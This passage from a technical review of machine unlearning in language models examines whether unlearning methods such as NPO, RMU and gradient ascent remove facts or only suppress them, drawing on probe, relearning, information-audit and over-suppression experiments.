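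The opposing view is that, in practice, unlearning only needs to prevent disclosure. People who want private data, copyrighted passages or weapons instructions removed from a chatbot mostly want to stop users from getting them. Retraining a large model without this material to check the result is usually too expensive, and the retrained model may not behave as they want. Its answer might be made up, or might be correct because the same information appears elsewhere in the training data. Even Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to access. They aim to remove it partly because it is difficult to show that every attempt to extract it will fail.

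Yoon, Jun and No accept that non-disclosure is valuable and often sufficient, but object to treating it as evidence that the data no longer influences the model. They argue that if retraining is too expensive, researchers should name the best available substitute or claim a different goal. Their point about wording is reasonable, but their definition of unlearning would exclude much of the field. Yu and colleagues' result implies that a method using only forget-set gradients can't meet that definition for every training history.

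Some researchers take intermediate positions. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes testing whether information stays inaccessible across languages, media and deliberate attempts to recover it, but does not claim that passing proves it is inaccessible. Yoon, Jun and No would also accept "unlearning" as a general term if researchers added qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", and used the evidence appropriate to each. Similarly, Deeb and Roger ask anyone who proposes a method to state whether it is meant to remove information or only make it harder to access.

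## Checking internal diagnostics on models whose contents are known, 2025 to 2026

Output scores can't show that knowledge has left a model, so researchers also examine its activations and weights. These internal tests need checking too, because when a probe finds no trace of a fact, the fact may be gone or may be encoded in a form the probe can't detect. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore ran the tests on models built with or without certain facts. Other recent studies examine where in a network unlearning acts, which helps explain why Kaleem's tests disagreed.

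### Where in the network unlearning acts

Much of the change from unlearning seems to happen close to the output. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that small weight changes, especially near the output layer, can ruin a model's answers while leaving the structure of its internal features intact, so the forgotten knowledge is easy to recover. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that many methods appear successful mainly because the last layer's features no longer match the classifier that uses them.

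*TULIP* (2026) suggests why changes to late layers are enough to block an answer. It transfers activations from a model that knows a fact to one that never learned it. Beyond a certain layer, the second model can turn these activations into the right answer as well as the first. The later layers therefore seem to convert activations into words regardless of which facts the model has learned, and a method that interferes with them could block an answer without changing the earlier computation that produces it. The layer where this begins varies widely from one forgotten token to another.

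Unlearned examples also remain distinguishable from text the model has never seen. *SoK* describes an experiment with gradient ascent in which the activations for retained and never-seen data stayed close together, while those for the forget set formed a distant cluster. When the researchers put a question about the forget set next to an ordinary question, the activations moved towards that cluster and the model answered the ordinary question less well. *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson, 2026) finds a related difference using only the loss, by comparing the loss on an example with the loss on closely related versions of it. The loss is nearly flat around unlearned examples and much more sharply curved around retained or unseen ones, even when the losses on the examples themselves overlap.

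Muhamed and Smith (2025), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, studied how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Their measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the region of nearly equal loss around the current weights shrinks as one tightens the tolerance ε:

volume of the region ∝ ε^λ

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight doesn't matter, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ is 1/2. A lower coefficient means the loss effectively depends on fewer weights.

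Researchers made small language models forget text about Harry Potter. The models had 1 to 28 million weights and had been trained on simple children's stories. Gradient ascent lowered the coefficient about equally in every layer, which fits the indiscriminate damage seen in the models' outputs. RMU caused a jump at the layer it targets, so the measurement could identify that layer. NPO produced its own pattern across the layers. These patterns help identify the method and the damage it did, but they don't show whether the model still holds a particular fact.

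### An audit measured in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured how much a model's activations reveal about whether a text belongs to the forget set. If half the texts do, a perfect answer is worth one bit of information and a random guess is worth none. They train one probe on the original model's last hidden layer and another on the unlearned model's, and push the two to make the same predictions. The information available to both probes is what they call residual knowledge, and the information available only from the original model is unlearned knowledge:

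information in the original model = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

These are their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU:

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
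| Retrained | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

All five methods left more information than retraining did, including SimNPO and RMU, which have good forget quality. The methods ranked in the same order on two other models. Residual knowledge correlated with how often attackers could reverse the unlearning. On Llama, the correlation was 0.60 for attacks by fine-tuning, compared with 0.41 for a standard membership test.

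Every method starts from the same original model, so the last two columns should add up to the same total for each. But the total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so the errors in these estimates are nearly as large as the differences between the methods.

The audit also detects only that a text belongs to the forget set. A model could have lost every fact about an author but mark her name as something to avoid, or it could lose the mark and keep the facts. The audit's measurement in bits therefore can't be compared directly with the results of tests that try to recover the facts.

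### Hard examples, and changes to the wrong weights

Some examples resist unlearning more than others. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, predict which ones from the circuits in the original model. A circuit is the set of connections between a network's components that matter most for a particular answer. Cheng and colleagues first use trial unlearning to find a group of examples that the model forgets easily and another that it hardly forgets. They then compare the circuit for each new example with the circuits for these two groups:

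difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy) ÷ [(1 − similarity to easy) + (1 − similarity to hard)]

An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one has a difficulty of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

On TOFU, NPO's forgetting score was 54.0 for the standard forget set, 57.9 for examples that Cheng and colleagues had predicted would be easy to unlearn and 35.7 for those predicted to be hard. The easy examples relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, and the hard ones on later connections, some leading directly to the output. The forgetting score depends only on how much the model's answers overlap with the true ones. Cheng and colleagues' method therefore predicts how hard it is to stop the model from giving an answer, which may differ from how hard it is to remove the knowledge.

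A circuit analysis can't confirm where a model stores a fact, because nobody knows the true location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) fixed the location beforehand. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and let that group's data change only those weights. Data from three of the groups formed the forget set.

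After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues checked whether the weights that stored the forget set had changed differently from the others. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the storage area ranks higher than one from outside it, so a method that did not target the right weights at all would score 0.5. They ranked the weights in several ways, such as by the size of the change or by whether it reversed the original training, and used each method's best score. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO caused more forgetting than the two other methods tested, but it scored only 0.515.

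They also ran gradient difference while allowing it to change only the correct weights. It scored 0.915, which is unsurprising given that restriction. When they fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address 200 times, they recovered fewer addresses with this method than with any other.

This suggests that changing the correct weights makes forgetting last longer, but SimNPO was just as robust for phone and licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues ran gradient difference only with access to the correct weights, so some of its advantage may come from the loss function.

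An ordinary model may have no such storage area. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories may be spread across the network. *Behemoth* (2026) replaced the activations in one layer at a time in a model trained entirely on artificial facts, and found no sign that different kinds of fact depended on different layers.

Knowledge that people want to keep may also share much of its structure with the forget set. To test whether this overlap causes side effects, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models with 254 million weights each on the same Wikipedia text. In the final part of training, they let biology articles change only a small set of weights. The length of this part varied between models, from none of training to all of it. The longer it was, the more a model's activations for biology differed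 from those for other subjects.

They then made each model unlearn biology and compared the damage to other knowledge at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With both RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the damage was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the ordinarily trained one. With a third method it was 1.3 times lower, but the margins of error overlapped.

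They didn't test NPO, although the weighted gradient ascent, like NPO, concentrates on tokens the model still predicts confidently. The special training may also have changed other properties of the models, as Wybitul and colleagues point out. Still, the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so side effects depend on the model as well as the method.

### Present, absent and suppressed facts

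Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12, such as Paris, Cairo or Oslo. Each city is a single token, so the model's answer, a probe and the logit lens all measure the same thing. There were 48 people to forget, 60 to retain and 48 controls whom no model ever learned about. The experiment used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights in 12 layers, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million weights in 28 layers. For each, Kaleem built three kinds of comparison model, called anchors:

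- The present anchor learned about the people to forget and the people to retain, and never underwent unlearning.
- The absent anchor started from the same base model but learned only about the people to retain. Kaleem trained it three times with different random seeds.
- The suppressed anchors started from the present anchor and underwent NPO with a retain term, but Kaleem froze their lower layers.

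Training could change only the last one or three layers of GPT-2, and the last one or seven layers of Qwen3. The frozen layers produce the same activations as in the present anchor, so any fact they encode is still there, whatever the model answers. Facts encoded only in later layers are not guaranteed to remain. *TULIP*'s results suggest that the depth at which facts are encoded varies, but the internal tests still found clear traces in these models.

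A badly damaged model also stops giving forgotten answers, so Kaleem compared models only at a matched operating point. This was the earliest checkpoint that met three conditions:

- accuracy on the forget people was at most 15%, where random guessing gives 8.3%;
- accuracy on the retain people was at least 80% of the present anchor's;
- perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times the present anchor's.

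Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so higher values mean worse predictions.

The suppressed anchors reached this point easily, but many models in which unlearning could change every layer did not. On GPT-2, two of the three NPO runs succeeded, while the third forgot the cities only after its perplexity had passed the limit. Gradient difference failed in the same way, and RMU did not bring accuracy on the forget people below 99% before perplexity exceeded the limit. On Qwen3, no NPO run succeeded at first. After seeing this, Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 for NPO and gradient difference and gave RMU 1,500 steps instead of 600. All three NPO runs then qualified, and one of them would have met the original limit too. RMU barely met the original limit, and gradient difference failed again. The results for full unlearning therefore come from five NPO runs and one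 RMU run.

### What the tests could distinguish

Each test gives every forget person a score. Kaleem compared a model's 48 scores with the absent anchor's using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from the model is higher than one from the anchor. A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts, while 1 means all the model's scores are higher than the anchor's. For the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forget people and measured the gain in accuracy on the other half, compared with the gain from fine-tuning on people no model had learned about.

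These are the results for the suppressed anchors, which still contained the facts:

| Test | GPT-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely city, training wording | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Most likely city, new wording | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, highest value in middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 |

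All three internal tests separated suppressed facts from facts never learned, but the models' answers did not. When Kaleem compared the absent anchors with each other, the probe and logit-lens scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.56, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the difference.

The answer test failed partly because Kaleem selected the suppressed anchors for low accuracy on the forget people. The failure still shows that a model can pass such a test with the facts intact, so passing it doesn't prove removal. Another output measure, the probability of the right city, was very informative, so this conclusion doesn't extend to all output tests.

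Kaleem also used known cases to reject a rule from an earlier, unpublished version of the study. The rule counted a change as specific to the forget set if activations for that set moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the control people. LEACE, which removes all linear information about a chosen concept, failed at every layer of GPT-2, with ratios between 1.08 and 1.40. A suppressed anchor passed at Qwen3's last layer, with a ratio of 1.60. How far activations move is evidently a poor guide to how much information they lose.

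That earlier version also contained a software error. When GPT-2 processed several prompts together, padding shifted the positions of the words, so the present anchor's measured recall of the cities of people in the forget set was only 38%, when it should have been 100%. In an unlearned model, the same error could easily have looked like forgetting.

### Probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the same tests to the models in which unlearning could change every layer:

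| Test | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Both methods appeared to have removed the facts when measured with probes. On Qwen3, probes identified the right city for 11% to 17% of the forget people after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% for the absent anchor. But Kaleem found that the same models relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never learned them. The facts in the two halves are independent, as in Deeb and Roger's test, so a real advantage must come from information still in the weights.

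The conflict is clear for RMU but less so for NPO. On Qwen3, NPO's relearning scores are no higher than its last-layer probe scores of 0.57 to 0.62, which Kaleem reads as a sign that the facts are gone. Much of the contrast comes from another scale, which sets the absent anchor's average to 0 and the present anchor's to 1. NPO then scores 0.01 to 0.11 with a probe and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. But the present anchor already knows every city and can gain almost nothing from relearning, so even a small gain can put another model near 1. RMU scores 3.2. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the anchors barely differ.

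The relearning test used only one absent anchor, a model that never learned the facts, so it is unknown how much two such models would differ. Unlearned models can also relearn less than a model that never had the data. When *UNO* tested image generators on handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained model learned.

Kaleem suggests that the conflict, if real, arises because the weights stay close to their values before unlearning, even though the activations no longer carry a linear signal of the facts. Distillation experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues fit this idea, because copying an unlearned model's behaviour into fresh weights made relearning much slower. Those experiments didn't use probes, so their link to Kaleem's explanation is an inference.

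The probes may also have missed information that was still in the network. A linear probe can't detect information that is encoded nonlinearly, and the 48 forgotten people were spread across 12 cities, with only about four per city. Whichever explanation is right, a developer shouldn't stop unlearning just because probe accuracy has fallen to chance.

### Far below the level of a model that never learned

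Over-suppression was the only sign that appeared in every unlearned model. The absent anchor gave the right city an average log probability of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3, and all the unlearned models gave it a much lower probability. An even guess among the 12 cities would give −2.5, so the absent anchors probably favoured a wrong city with some confidence. The table splits each unlearned model's drop below the absent anchor, in nats, into the part that also affected the control people and the further drop for the forgotten people.

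| Model | Drop for control people | Further drop for forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed (last layer trained) | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 | 23.7–26.5 |
| Qwen3, suppressed (last layer trained) | 20.6–21.4 | 38.8–39.4 | 59.4–60.8 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 23.2–46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

A drop of 23.7 nats makes the right city about 20 billion times less likely. On GPT-2, nearly two thirds of NPO's drop also occurred for people no model had learned about, so most of it was general damage. On Qwen3, general damage made up between 30% and 43% of the drop. RMU did almost no general damage.

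Kaleem says this test takes the fewest resources of the group because it uses only the model's output probabilities. But it also requires a matching model that never learned the facts, which is rarely available for a large language model.

The extra drop may not mean that a model singles out the right city, because NPO might have made all 12 cities unlikely for the forgotten people. Comparing them with the control people can't rule that out. A better check would compare the right city with the other 11 for the same person. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a check of this kind for models that also accept images. If unlearning moved the right answer from first place to last, an attacker could recover it by choosing the least likely option. With the paper's method, the right answer came last among four options 24% of the time, close to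 the 25% expected by chance.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, ran a similar experiment on nine models with up to 1.7 billion weights. They trained each model on a few invented facts, made it unlearn four of them, and compared it with a model retrained without those four. Five random seeds per model gave 45 test cases, and the experiment produced 820 unlearned models in total.

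Kaleem cites one of Yang and Yeung's results as the same phenomenon, but it runs in the opposite direction. Some of their unlearned models closely matched the retrained model on the wording used in training. When the facts were reworded, these models had a loss 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned. That makes the facts about 17 times more likely, so the models had kept some of the knowledge. Yang and Yeung also found that gradient ascent and NPO often pushed the loss on the forgotten facts far above the retrained model's, which does agree with Kaleem's findings.

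Yang and Yeung also measured how much retrained models differ from one another by repeating the retraining three times for one model from each of five families. For 90% of the facts, the difference in loss was at most 0.93 nats in the median family and at most 2.92 nats in the noisiest. A gap of one or two nats from a single retrained model may therefore reflect only this variation. NPO's gaps in Kaleem's experiment are much larger.

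A model can also pass such a test without having forgotten anything. Yang and Yeung took models that still knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers meant to be forgotten. In 12 of the 45 cases, this happened to bring the scores close enough to the retrained model's to pass every check that did not involve further training. Over-suppression is therefore good evidence that a model differs from one that never learned the facts, but its absence is weak evidence that the facts are gone.

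### What a changed answer can mean

None of these studies used unlearning to explain why a model gives a particular answer, so their relevance to experiments that do is an inference. Suppose a model changes its answer about a drug after researchers make it unlearn a set of medical articles. The researchers want to know whether it lost knowledge that it had used to reach the original answer. But the answer could also change because the model lost access to knowledge it still holds, because unlearning suppressed certain words too strongly, or because it damaged the model more widely.

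For Kaleem's suppressed anchors, training the last layer alone stopped the models from naming the cities, which shows how easily a model can lose access to knowledge. Yoon and colleagues found that access can depend on a few words. When they gave an unlearned model the opening of a forgotten answer without the author's name, it completed the answer with the right name about 90% of the time.

If the model loses all access to a fact, a changed answer still suggests that it used the fact before. That inference fails if training only made the answer harder to say. One control would be to repeat the unlearning with every layer frozen except the last. If the answer changes just as often, the change isn't evidence that the model lost the underlying knowledge. Researchers could also fine-tune the unlearned model on unrelated facts and see whether the old answer returns. If the answer never changed,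 they would still need to check that the earlier layers had stopped using the fact.

Over-suppression can make a source seem more important than it was. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) proves that forcing an answer's probability below the level supported by the retained data must move the model away from one retrained on that data alone. Suppose a model learned about a drug's side effect from both articles and websites. If it were retrained without the articles, it might still give the right answer with a probability of 0.4. If NPO pushes that probability down to 0.01, the answer will probably change, and researchers will wrongly conclude that it depended on the articles.

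The obvious control is to stop unlearning once the probability reaches the retrained model's level. Without a retrained model, researchers could estimate that level from similar facts that the model never learned, as Yang and Yeung do in one of their tests. But those facts have to be as easy to guess as the forgotten ones. On TOFU, the retrained model had a loss of about 8 nats on new facts but only about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten ones, because it could infer much of the style of their answers. Yang and Yeung's test rejected every unlearned model on that benchmark.

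To detect wider damage, researchers should test the model on matched material that it was not supposed to forget, comparing probabilities as well as counting changed answers. In Kaleem's experiment, NPO lowered the probability of the correct city for the control people by 10 to 17 nats in models that had passed the checks on retained facts and ordinary text. FUR's specificity check could miss such damage because it counts changed answers to unrelated questions. Unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text, as Mitsuhashi and colleagues did, would help to detect damage confined to the question itself.

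The controls should use the same model and closely related subjects, because Wybitul and colleagues found that side effects depend on how much structure the subjects share. When an experiment ranks several facts or sentences by importance, Cheng and colleagues' results imply that training against each one for the same number of steps will make the model forget some much less than others. Those will look unimportant even if the answer depends on them. Unlearning each to the same degree before asking the question again would make the comparison fairer.
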